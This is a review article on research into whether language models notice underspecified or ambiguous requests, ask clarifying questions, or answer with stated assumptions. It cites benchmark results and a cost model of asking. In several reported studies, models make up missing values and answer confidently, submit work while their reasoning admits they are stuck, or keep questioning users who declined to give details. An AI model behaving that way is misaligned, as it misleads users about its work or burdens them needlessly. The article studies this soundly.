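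The explanations are weak evidence that the models had already noticed the problem, because asking for one tells the model that the question is unanswerable, and a flaw is easier to find once you know it exists. The interrupted answers are better evidence, but the original prompt had offered "I don't know" as a reply, and a single such reply at any stopping point was enough to count as noticing. The models also gave this reply less often, and with less confidence, in failed runs than in runs that ended in abstention. It seems fairer to say that many of the models considered the possibility that the question was unanswerable but didn't settle on it than to say that they knew and answered anyway.

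The proposed remedy uses a probe to estimate, at the end of each stretch of reasoning, how likely the problem is to be unanswerable. If the estimate is high enough, a program inserts a warning that the question may lack information and an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on anything missing. The program also cuts the reasoning short. On SUM, this raised abstention from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% for the strongest, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

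The warning seems to have helped the models find the flaw as well as admit it. The weakest model gave a correct reason for abstaining on 14.4% of the problems before the warning and 53.2% after it. Cutting the reasoning short without a warning raised its rate of made-up answers from 27.8% to 33.4%. But the warning suggests to the models that a problem may be flawed, which an unprompted test is supposed to avoid. Its success therefore doesn't show whether the models had already noticed the gap but lacked the confidence to say so, or noticed it only after the warning.

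### Research questions with details removed

Wen and colleagues used requests that are closer to what people ask. They first collected 203 pairs of questions from three junior researchers, each pair containing a researcher's first attempt and final version. In 176 pairs, the final version added information, usually a limit on the scope (such as a time period or population), a precise technical term or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks to create 1,922 incomplete questions.

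They tested DR Tulu 8B and Tongyi DeepResearch, two fairly small models trained for this kind of research, and GPT-5.4 with the same tools as DR Tulu. The table covers the 886 questions from which they removed every applicable type of detail. Its figures are averages of the published shares for the three benchmarks, weighted by number of questions.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
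|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu 8B | 1% | 17% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1% | 10% | 89% |

"Unaware" was also the most common label in nearly every other combination of agent, benchmark and type of missing detail. The main exceptions were DR Tulu's runs on DeepResearch Bench, where it stated an assumption for 51% of the questions with every type of detail removed. GPT-5.4 asked more often when more was missing. On ResearchQA, the largest benchmark, it asked the user for clarification on 1.7% of the questions that lacked only their scope and 18.1% of those that lacked every type of detail. DR Tulu doesn't support multi-turn conversations, so its low rate of asking is less informative, but it could still have mentioned the missing information in its report.

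Missing a gap did not always lower a report's score. When "moderate-to-severe" was removed from a question about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis, DR Tulu's report discussed severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score. Another question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of the operation, the report shifted toward bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Many of the gaps did matter, since removing every detail lowered average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark.

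Reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it was unaware of the gap in three of the four conditions (one for each type of missing detail and one for all of them together). Wen and colleagues suggest that the unnoticed gaps may have been mild enough for the agent to guess what the user meant, whereas the agent noticed a gap when the user's intent was more uncertain. If so, noticing did not make the reports worse, and the "Unaware" column overstates how often the agents missed a gap that mattered.

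This is still the strongest evidence that models often fail to notice missing information, since the agents got no hint and a remark anywhere would have counted as noticing. Wen and colleagues don't report labels for the complete questions, but if the agents state assumptions about those too, the table overstates how many real gaps they recognized. The agents' web searches also suggest that they filled the gap from what they had learned in training. When the scope was missing, more of the search terms came from neither the user's question nor the documents found so far.

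### Agents that search the web or write code

An agent that keeps searching may recognize that several answers fit, even if it never asks which one the user wants. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, using DiscoBench, a benchmark of 211 multi-step questions, mainly in Chinese, that contain 463 planted problems. One question mentions a game by Pathea Games that "won an award", which fits two games. If the agent asks the right question, a simulated user names the award.

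Tao and colleagues tested eleven models with a prompt that didn't mention ambiguity and with one that reminded the agent to look out for it and ask when necessary. Among the ten models with usable results for both, the reminder raised the average F1 for detecting ambiguity from 45.3% to 64.9%. But the benchmark counts an ambiguity as detected only if the agent asks the right question about it. An agent that found two award-winning games matching a request and picked one without asking would count as having missed the ambiguity. The scores therefore don't show whether an agent failed to notice an ambiguity or noticed it and didn't ask.

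The number of searches was meant to help with this. Nine of the models reached the same 146 ambiguous steps, and the table shows what they did there on average.

| Behavior at an ambiguous step | Share of steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed after three searches or fewer | 31% | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 35% | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 32% | 93.4% |
| Asked before searching | 1% | Not reported |

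Tao and colleagues say that repeated searching often means the agent already knows of several candidates, so they describe the second row as runs where the agent was uncertain but didn't ask. That is plausible for some runs, but an agent may also search repeatedly because the first results were poor. Tao and colleagues also set the threshold at three searches because that was the median in successful runs without a question, so about half of those runs would fall on each side whatever the agents had noticed. Reading the agents' reasoning would be a better way to tell what they noticed.

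*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) examined what coding agents wrote. It used 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and each had three to five planted gaps. For example, one task requires counting "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". The agents had a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% of those in the software tasks, while GPT-5.4 asked about 23% and 27%, respectively.

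A judge model then classified more than 3,600 failed runs, and the models seemed to fail for different reasons. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong beliefs. Claude often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway, which happened in 45% of its failures in one of the paper's three categories. "Knowing but not showing" may therefore describe Claude's behavior on these tasks fairly well but GPT-5.4's rather badly.

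Some other coding benchmarks can show how well an agent asks questions, but not whether it would think to ask on its own, because they tell it to ask. The system prompt in *ClarEval* (2026) tells the agent to ask clarifying questions if an instruction is ambiguous or lacks critical details, and *SWE-Clar* (2026) has a separate agent question the client before any work starts.

### Deleted numbers and vague goals

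These results vary widely. The table estimates how often models showed no sign of noticing a problem when they answered without asking or abstaining. The estimates for the first two rows assume that a model noticed the missing information whenever it abstained. A manual check of 200 abstentions supports this assumption for the second row.

| Study | Type of request | Answers with no sign of noticing |
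|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Word problems with a number removed | 0–22% |
| *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* | Incomplete questions in mathematics, history, science and medicine | 60–67% |
| Tao and colleagues | Web searches with several steps | About 47%, if more than three searches count as noticing |
| Wen and colleagues | Research questions with all applicable details removed | 83–89% |

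Liu and colleagues and Trinh and colleagues don't give figures that allow the same calculation.

Some of the variation comes from how the researchers measured noticing. The second study includes problems from the dataset that Fan and colleagues built, yet the two studies' results are far apart. Fan and colleagues counted a single paragraph of doubt as noticing, whereas the second study counted only reasoning that explicitly identified a missing or ambiguous condition. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses a strict rule, counting a sentence that expresses uncertainty only if it says that information is missing. A fair comparison would apply one judge to the same models on both kinds of request, with complete versions of each as a baseline.

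The type of request probably matters too. In the problem about Janet's eggs, the model has to subtract one from a number it doesn't have, so it can't finish the calculation without inventing a value. But an agent given a research question with the time period removed can find sources, write a long report and cite everything correctly without needing the missing detail. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) notes that a model can silently fill in presumed values and still produce a confident answer. Similarly, in *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long office tasks, agents that lacked details of the expected output produced work that was technically correct under some interpretation but didn't fully meet the user's needs.

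Even within mathematics, models mention some gaps much more readily than others. Fan and colleagues also made problems by pairing a story with an unrelated question, such as asking how many pencils a girl has after a story about a boy's cookies. GPT-4o abstained on 96.3% of these, compared with 46.9% of the word problems that lacked a number and 15.4% of competition problems that lacked a condition. Recognizing that a competition problem needs the missing condition can take a good deal of mathematics.

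In longer tasks, a model may not be able to see a gap until it has started work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of each database task and the tool for asking, its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. The drop was smallest for contradictory instructions, which an agent can often spot in the description.

Exploring is less likely to reveal missing information when every interpretation leads to an answer. The models in DiscoBench often detected false statements more easily than descriptions that fit several things. One question calls the Netherlands the "Land of Hajimi", a nickname the researchers invented, so a search finds no such country. Another depends on a city that hosts one of the "top three" beer festivals. An agent that reads this as the top three in the world finds Munich, and one that reads it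 as the top three in China finds Harbin. Either search succeeds without showing the agent that the user may have meant the other city.

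## The abilities needed between noticing and asking

A model that notices a gap in a request still has several things to get right before the user benefits. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, give the example "Can you plan a 3-day trip for me?" Handling this request well takes six steps:

1. Notice that something is missing.
2. Identify what is missing, such as the destination, dates, budget and preferred activities.
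3. Judge which of these matter enough to ask about.
4. Word a question that the user can answer.
5. Use the reply.
6. Stop asking once there is enough information to write the plan.

A model can notice that a request for a travel plan lacks details and still write a bad plan. Suppose it assumes a typical budget and asks only about the destination. The user says Kyoto and gets a plan that costs twice what they can afford. Or suppose the model asks about everything, learns that the user has $800 and wants to see temples, and then writes a standard Kyoto itinerary with expensive hotels. In both cases, the model would correctly call the original request incomplete if someone asked. But the bad plan would come from misjudging what matters or ignoring the reply, rather than from skipping a question it recognized as necessary.

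*ClarEval* gives the example of a vague request to "organize" some items with code. A GPT-5 coding model asked whether this meant sorting them, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items, then about their IDs, and took three turns to get to the sorting order. CodeLlama 70B sorted them by ID without asking. A study that only counted whether models asked would score the first two models the same.

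### Problems with a known number of missing facts

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a Harvard study from August 2026, separates some of these steps. Its 5,251 problems cover logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge, and extend those of QuestBench, in which only one fact was missing. The models, which include GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models, can ask for the missing facts one at a time.

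One mathematics example on the study's project page comes down to this:

F₃ = 3C − F₁ − F₂, with F₂ = 25

The model has to find F₃, so it needs both C and F₁. The smallest number of facts that is always enough to settle the answer, *k*, is 2 here. A model that asks for C and then answers has to invent F₁.

In one test, the models had to count the facts missing from a logic problem, from none to four. They answered "none" for only 0.6% of the problems, but when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, their answers were too low more than four times as often as too high.

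The researchers conclude that models recognize when context is insufficient but underestimate how much is missing. The evidence for recognition is limited because the question itself suggested that something was missing, and because there were no complete problems from which to measure a false alarm rate.

The models did worse when they had to pick out the missing facts. No model chose exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% of the time when three were. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little. They solved the problems when they were given the missing values, so poor logic doesn't explain these results.

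In the full task, where models asked questions and received answers, a bad first question usually did little harm. If the second question was useful, 12 of 14 models got enough information nearly as often (within five percentage points) as when the first question was useful. Stopping too soon was a bigger problem. On problems with three missing facts, models that kept asking questions over more turns tended to do better, while the quality of their first few questions hardly predicted success.

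The researchers also looked at what models wrote in their reasoning before the first question. Models more often obtained enough information when the facts they considered asking about were the ones they needed. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found almost no association between success and remarks that the problem lacked information. Many studies of unprompted noticing count such a remark as recognition, although a model can make it without identifying what to ask.

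A model must also be able to use the answers it gets. In the medical problems, an early finding determines which question should come next. A patient whose arm pain is worst in the hand needs different follow-up questions from one whose forearm hurts. Models reached the right conclusion less often when they collected the facts in the wrong order. When the researchers gave several models the same finished dialogue from a game of 20 Questions, the stronger models identified the hidden object more reliably. Kamiński and colleagues found that small models often failed to use a clarification they had received.

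These are formal problems with underspecified questions, and the researchers say explicitly that they don't study ambiguity. The low scores also depend on the subject. Recent models solved the first set of grade-school math problems so reliably that the researchers had to build a harder set.

### Vague, contradictory and uncooperative users

Luo and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary conversation. They collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, about 95% of them written by language models, in four groups:

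| Type of ambiguity | Example |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | "Please tell me about the seal." |
| Intent | "Help me write a report." |
| Contextual | "Tell me how to reach London." |
| Epistemic (about shared knowledge or standards) | "Recommend a good movie." |

A fifth group covers ambiguity in the user's later replies. Each conversation continues in six ways, one for each type of simulated user. For example, after the assistant asks about a trip, the precise user supplies a city, dates, a budget and an interest in temples. The vague user says "somewhere in Japan in early spring". Another user goes off topic by asking whether Japan is safe, a fourth gives contradictory answers about the budget, and a fifth wants to see the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto. The last refuses to give details, saying anything is fine. The assistant should answer after the precise reply and the refusal, and ask again after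 the other four.

The prompt told the models to ask for clarification when a request was unclear and, as in CLAMBER, to begin each reply by labeling it an answer or a clarifying question. With this prompt, ten models asked for clarification on 53% to 89% of the opening requests, while Su and Cardie's models did so on at most 5% of ambiguous questions. But every opening request was ambiguous, so a model that always asked would have scored 100%.

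Luo and colleagues report that accuracy then fell as conversations went on. Across the ten models it averaged 77% on the first turn, 54% on the second and 49% on the third. Much of this decline probably comes from the scoring. For every model, the second-turn score is almost exactly its first-turn score multiplied by its average score across the six types of user. For Claude Sonnet 4.5:

0.751 × 0.748 = 0.562 (reported: 0.563)

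This would be expected if a conversation counted as correct on the second turn only when the model had also been right on the first, because the score would then fall even if the model were equally good on both turns.

The results for each type of user are more informative. The table shows how often six of the models asked again, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | After a vague, off-topic, contradictory or false reply | After a precise reply | After a refusal |
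|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 63% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 51% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 31% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74% | 6% | 40% |
| o3 | 68% | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 3% | 27% |

Luo and colleagues describe a consistent bias toward asking too little, but in these figures most models erred more by asking too much. On average, the ten models answered too soon after 22% of the replies that called for another question, but asked again after 34% of the precise replies and 56% of the refusals. Gemini asked another question about six times in seven when the user had just said "anything is fine" and wanted a plan.

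Some of those extra questions may be reasonable, because a precise reply to one question can leave another detail open, but a model that keeps asking after a refusal has failed to use the reply or to stop. Qwen2.5 7B had nearly the opposite problem. It responded to about 87% of the opening requests with a question but answered after most replies, including most of the vague, contradictory and false ones, much as if following a rule to ask once.

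Luo and colleagues made small models more accurate without retraining them. Their system calls the same model several times to extract the known facts, guess the type of user, track what is missing and decide whether to ask. Accuracy on the second turn rose from 71% to 88% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58% to 88% for Qwen2.5 7B, so the models must have had much of the necessary ability already. However, the system also gave them the benchmark's own list of user types, which a real assistant wouldn't have.

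### Coding agents with permission to ask

Telling a model that it may ask questions is a simple way to find out whether it is holding any back. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 real software issues. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each that left out the details needed for a fix. The agents received either the full issue or the summary, together with an instruction about questions. The neutral instruction told them to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead. The strong one said that success depended on having all the details and that they should always prioritize clarifying questions. Without an instruction about questions, the agents almost never asked.

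The table shows how often each agent asked at least one question.

| Model | Incomplete issue, neutral instruction | Complete issue, neutral instruction | Incomplete issue, strong instruction | Complete issue, strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
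| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the strong instruction, Llama asked about more of the incomplete issues than any other model. But it asked about the complete ones about as often, so its d′ was only about 0.1. The instruction made it ask about everything, which shows no ability to tell when a question is needed. Claude Sonnet 4's d′ rose from about 1.6 with the neutral instruction to 2.8 with the strong one. It also asked about fewer of the complete issues, so the strong instruction did more than make it more willing to ask.

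However, Sonnet 4's task was fairly easy. The summaries were much shorter than the originals and usually lacked their code and error messages, so an agent could tell the two apart without working out which detail it needed. The result is good evidence that Sonnet 4 could act on an obvious gap, but weaker evidence that it could act on a subtle one.

In a separate experiment, the agents learned from the prompt that the user was holding back useful details and that they should ask for them. This raised the share of issues they fixed by up to 74% compared with when they asked no questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full issues, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. Llama tended to ask very general questions, such as whether there were any known workarounds, which the simulated user often couldn't answer.

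Qwen3 Coder never asked questions when it had a choice. Even for the experiment with compulsory questions, the researchers had to add a phase in which it could write only questions. It then asked about six per issue, and the answers contained slightly more new information than Sonnet 4 got with four. An inability to write useful questions therefore doesn't explain its silence. The experiment doesn't show whether Qwen would have noticed the gaps by itself, because the researchers had told it about them in the prompt. It also made poor use of some answers, often searching the code for the files it needed to change after the user had named them.

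### Questions that users can answer

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined which questions help. One model wrote questions about an incomplete issue, a simulated user answered them, and a separate coding agent received the answers and tried to fix the problem. The study measured how often the agent succeeded across 250 issues.

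| Information given to the coding agent | Issues fixed | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete issue only | 22.4% | 0 |
| Answers to GPT-5 nano's questions | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Answers to questions from a specially trained 8B model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

GPT-5's questions recovered more than two-thirds of the success lost because of the missing details. But only about 37% of them were about something missing from the incomplete issue and present in the full one. The rest were about information that the issue already contained or that the user probably didn't have. For a bug that put unwanted spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked the user for the generated typesetting code and asked whether it contained explicit spaces or "TeX glue", stretchable space that the typesetting program inserts. The small trained model asked for screenshots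 of the correct and incorrect output.

It fixed only three more of the 250 issues than GPT-5 did, but it needed about two fewer questions per issue. The difference in burden on a real user could be larger than this suggests, since some of GPT-5's questions would have taken a lot of work to answer. The experiment doesn't test noticing, because the models were told to write questions about missing information.

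### Several gaps and subtle gaps

Permission to ask helps less when gaps are harder to spot or there are several of them. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 programming problems. At each turn, the model had to ask a single question if it found an ambiguity, and otherwise write the program. The problems needed 1.6 questions on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.2, though many of Gemini's questions weren't about the missing information.

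When one piece of information was missing, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, asked the right question 30% of the time. When two were missing, no model asked for both more than 8% of the time. Longer reasoning didn't help Sonnet 4.5, which asked slightly fewer questions with it than without it.

However, some of these problems may not have needed a question. In one published failure, Fang and colleagues had deleted a sentence guaranteeing that a stack of cards never runs out. The remaining text says that the stack starts with 100 cards and allows at most 100 operations, so the guarantee still follows. The model's program crashed because it started with an empty stack, contrary to the text. In another failure, they had removed an example of a shortest palindrome, but the problem still asked for the shortest one. Both models made ordinary mistakes, and it seems unfair to count the fact that they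 didn't ask as a failure to clarify.

Newer models seem to have similar trouble. *CONTRA* (2026) tested coding agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini on the same benchmark, and reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. One of those methods comes from *Ask or Assume?* (2026), which had found that its system of several cooperating agents asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. That pattern is a good sign, but a system can show it and still miss many of the questions that matter.

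Trinh and colleagues also measured how many of an agent's questions were useful, meaning that they concerned one of the planted gaps. For Claude Opus 4.6, 54% were useful on database tasks and 26% on software engineering tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro found almost as many of the database gaps as Claude, but only 36% of its questions were useful. Claude solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. Success rates with missing information were low partly because an agent could fail a task by missing a single gap.

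### Unused ability and missing ability

If a one-line instruction is enough to make a model ask well-placed questions, the model must already have been able to ask them. On the summarized software issues, such an instruction was enough for Claude Sonnet 4 and partly enough for Claude Sonnet 3.5. With a medium-strength instruction, Sonnet 3.5 asked questions about 91% of the incomplete issues and 24% of the complete ones. For these models and tasks, not asking by default is better explained by failing to use the ability than by lacking it.

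Llama 3.1 70B's questions fit the opposite explanation, since it asked indiscriminately and learned little from the replies. So do the results on logic problems with two or more missing facts, where even models told how many facts to look for usually chose the wrong ones. CLAMBER's finding that models of its time wrote poor clarifying questions also fits this explanation.

Many models can't accurately be described as simply having or lacking the ability to clarify. In CLAM, a sentence encouraging it to ask questions hardly helped a GPT-3 model, but a program that made it classify each user question first helped a lot. Qwen3 Coder could write good questions only when forced to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked readily in conversation but often kept asking after it got a precise answer.

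An instruction that permits questions can also prompt the model to look for ambiguity. *LHAW* tells its agents that the task "may be missing critical information", so their good questions show that they can identify a gap, but not that they would have looked for one without the warning.

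## When answering without asking is the right response

Even when a model can do everything needed to clarify a request, it may do better to answer without asking. Almost everyone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out will probably be satisfied with the general release date, and asking whether they meant the London premiere would mostly annoy them. A model could correctly call the user's question ambiguous and still be right to answer it directly.

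### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that a request has several readings, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Count a right answer as worth 1 and a wrong one as worth 0. A model that answers without asking should choose the likeliest reading, and it succeeds with the largest of the probabilities, p_max. If it asks, let *a* be the probability that the exchange ends in the right answer, and *c* the cost of the exchange to the user. Asking pays when

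a − c > p_max

If a = 0.9 and c = 0.1, asking is worth 0.8, whatever the readings are. A c of 0.1 means that the user would give up a tenth of the value of a right answer to avoid the extra exchange.

Readings at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2: the best guess is worth 0.5, so the model should ask.

Readings at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05: the best guess is worth 0.9, so it should answer.

In deciding whether to ask, the probability of the most likely reading matters much more than the number of readings. A model has good reason to ask when a request has two equally likely readings, but not when it has ten and nine users in ten mean the same one.

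The value of *a* is below 1 because a question can miss the point, the user can leave, and the model can misuse the reply. It may be much lower for weak models. In the experiment by Kamiński and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B did slightly worse when a program made it ask at exactly the right turns, though the simulated user would have revealed the missing facts anyway. With a = 0.6 and c = 0.1, asking is worth only 0.5, no more than guessing among the first set of readings. A model that handles clarifications badly should therefore ask less often.

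On DiscoBench, the benchmark for search agents, agents succeeded 93% of the time after asking a question and at most 57% of the time after guessing. If those figures are good estimates of p_max and *a*, asking is better unless the inconvenience to the user outweighs a third of the value of a right answer. The real advantage of asking is probably smaller, since the agents may have asked at the easier steps and a simulated user replies more reliably than a person.

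### Lists and stated assumptions

A model can also list the readings with an answer to each. If each reading after the first costs the user *r* to read, a list of *n* readings is worth

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − r(n − 1)

So a reading belongs on the list only if its probability is higher than *r*. With *r* = 0.06, a list of three readings is worth 0.88. That beats both asking and guessing when the readings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, guessing is slightly better than listing, because each extra reading adds 0.05 and subtracts 0.06. In general, a complete list beats guessing if the total subtracted for the extra readings is less than 1 − p_max, and it beats asking if that total is less than 1 − (a − c), which is 0.2 here.

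The question about Annie easily meets this condition because each reading adds only a name and a year, but a request for a travel plan doesn't, because each reading needs its own itinerary. If r is 0.3, no list of readings from the first set is worth more than 0.5, so asking is better.

Another option is to answer and state the assumption. If the guess is right, the user loses only the moment it takes to read the note. If it is wrong, the user can correct it, which starts much the same exchange as a clarifying question would have. Suppose that the note costs 0.01 and that users always notice it. The reply is then worth

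p_max + (1 − p_max)(a − c) − 0.01

| Reply | Readings at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Readings at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent answer | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Clarifying question | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| List of all three readings | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Answer with a stated assumption | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Stating the assumption scores highest in both columns because the user needs a second exchange only when the guess was wrong. This depends on wrong answers being quick to read. If a wrong answer wastes another 0.2 of the user's time, the value in the first column falls to 0.79, just below the value of a clarifying question. A long report or an itinerary could easily waste more than that.

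The calculation supports answering without asking, but gives little support for leaving the assumed interpretation unstated. With these numbers, leaving it unstated is better only if the most likely interpretation has a probability of about 99% or more. That threshold drops to 97.5% if users notice half of the resulting errors themselves.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

So far a wrong answer has been worth nothing, but a wrong action can leave the user worse off than before. Let *L* be that additional loss. The best guess is now worth

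p_max − (1 − p_max)L

Suppose that the assistant does nothing if its question fails, so asking is still worth 0.8. With a reading at 0.9 and L = 5, guessing is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the assistant should ask. Guessing and asking are equally good when

p_max = (a − c + L) / (1 + L)

This threshold is 0.8 when L is 0, about 0.97 when L is 5 and about 0.99 when L is 20. An assistant that is 95% sure which folder the user wants to delete should probably ask, although 95% would be more than enough to answer a trivia question without asking.

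A list doesn't help here, because an assistant can't delete two folders and then let the user pick one. A note about the assumption helps only if it comes before the deletion and leaves the user time to object. But the assistant can often reduce *L* instead. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to archive the emails instead of deleting them, and to show the user the newsletters before unsubscribing. The assistant still asks for approval, but a misunderstanding would do little harm.

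### Builders who act first and check afterwards

People don't ask about every ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 dialogues in which pairs of people build structures in the block-based video game Minecraft. The architect can see the target structure but can't touch the blocks, and the builder places them by following the architect's instructions. Experts had already marked which phrases could refer to more than one thing, and other annotators had marked the questions.

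In 16 cases, a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one part of the structure. The human builders asked about none of them at the time. When the researchers gave language models the same conversations, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the phrases and a small DeepSeek-R1 model about three. Llama 2 13B asked about none, but it asked about up to three when the prompt encouraged it to reason first.

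In the 100 dialogues, the players asked each other 182 clarification questions and made 218 requests for confirmation. The clarification questions were mostly about underspecified instructions, in which the architect had left out something such as the color of the blocks or the direction of a row, and seldom about ambiguous ones. The builders also had a habit of placing some blocks and then asking "like that?", which none of the models did.

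Many of the ambiguous phrases were harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", the builder doesn't need to know exactly what "that" refers to. Guessing at others led to rework. When one architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the builder went ahead without asking and later had to make extensive revisions. Given the same instruction, a model asked whether it should mirror the blocks across the center.

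This is some evidence that guessing first can be sensible, but mainly in settings like Minecraft. The architect can see every block as the builder places it and object at once, and blocks are easy to remove, so each guess works much like a stated assumption. But when a chatbot is asked who played Annie and gives one name, the user can't see which film the answer refers to.

The study also provides little evidence of how often models ask by default. Its prompt required the models playing the builder to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear or ambiguous, and the human builders presumably received no such order. Madge and colleagues didn't measure whether the models' questions would have made building better or faster, so the builders may have been right to ignore most of the ambiguities.

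### Satisfied users who check less

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how users react to it. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026), 180 people used a language model assistant for six everyday decisions, with or without clarifying questions. People who were asked questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. This is some evidence that users don't mind questions, at least when they want a recommendation that suits their tastes.

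But the questions also made people less careful. The researchers had planted errors in some replies that broke a requirement the user had stated. People who had answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a faulty reply if the error was in the part of the decision that the questions had covered. For example, if an assistant asks what style of hotel someone likes and then recommends one in that style that exceeds their budget, the user may assume that the assistant has taken care of everything about the hotel.

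The formula for when asking is worthwhile omits this effect. It could be added to *c*, and it would matter most for assistants that often make mistakes after asking. It would presumably matter less for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for the small models that often failed to use a clarification.

Zheng and colleagues compared asking questions with not asking any, so their experiment doesn't show whether users would prefer a question to an answer with a stated assumption. That is the more important comparison if the table above is roughly right. A stated assumption might keep users alert by reminding them that the assistant could be wrong, or users might skip over it.

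### OpenAI's policy on asking

The 2025 Model Spec describes nearly the same trade-off. The assistant should weigh "the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the ...", and look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web before asking. It should usually attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. The Spec's examples show when OpenAI wants the assistant to ask first.

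| Request | Recommended reply | Reply that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Colleges in Rochester, New York, with an offer to cover another Rochester | Asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
| The roster of "the giants" | Asking which of three teams the user means | The San Francisco roster, without any sign that the user means that team |
| A Valentine's Day card for the user's husband | Asking about the tone and any special memories | A generic card |
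| What a pill is for, from a blurry photo of the bottle | Asking for the name of the medication | Guessing that it is ibuprofen |
| Python code to translate into JavaScript, with only code as output | Code for Node.js, with a comment that says so | Asking where the code will run |

Most of these examples fit the calculation. Most users who say Rochester presumably mean the one in New York, but no single team is the likely meaning of "the Giants." It would also be acceptable to cover all the teams, or to give the San Francisco roster if the assistant knows that the user is a fan. A wrong guess about a pill could hurt someone. In the last example, a program may be waiting for the code, so a question might never get an answer. The policy restricts clarifying questions to conversations with a person, unless the developer provides another way to ask. Even in the JavaScript example, the recommended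 reply states its assumption.

For long autonomous tasks, OpenAI wants the assistant and the user to agree in advance on what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. For example, if a user wants to book a business trip to London, the assistant sends one message before booking anything, in which it states several assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks for corrections. After that, it doesn't need approval for steps that the request obviously requires, but it should seek confirmation before doing anything beyond them.

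One reason for this arrangement is that constant requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically, which resembles what Zheng and colleagues found. Asking early is also practical, because a question in the middle of a long task may wait hours for a reply, and a wrong assumption at the start may waste hours of work. The policy also encourages the assistant to begin preliminary work while it waits, so that asking delays the task less.

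OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026, with one organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The approach to ambiguity seems to have changed little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. By his account, under the new version the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous question if possible and ask for clarification when needed.

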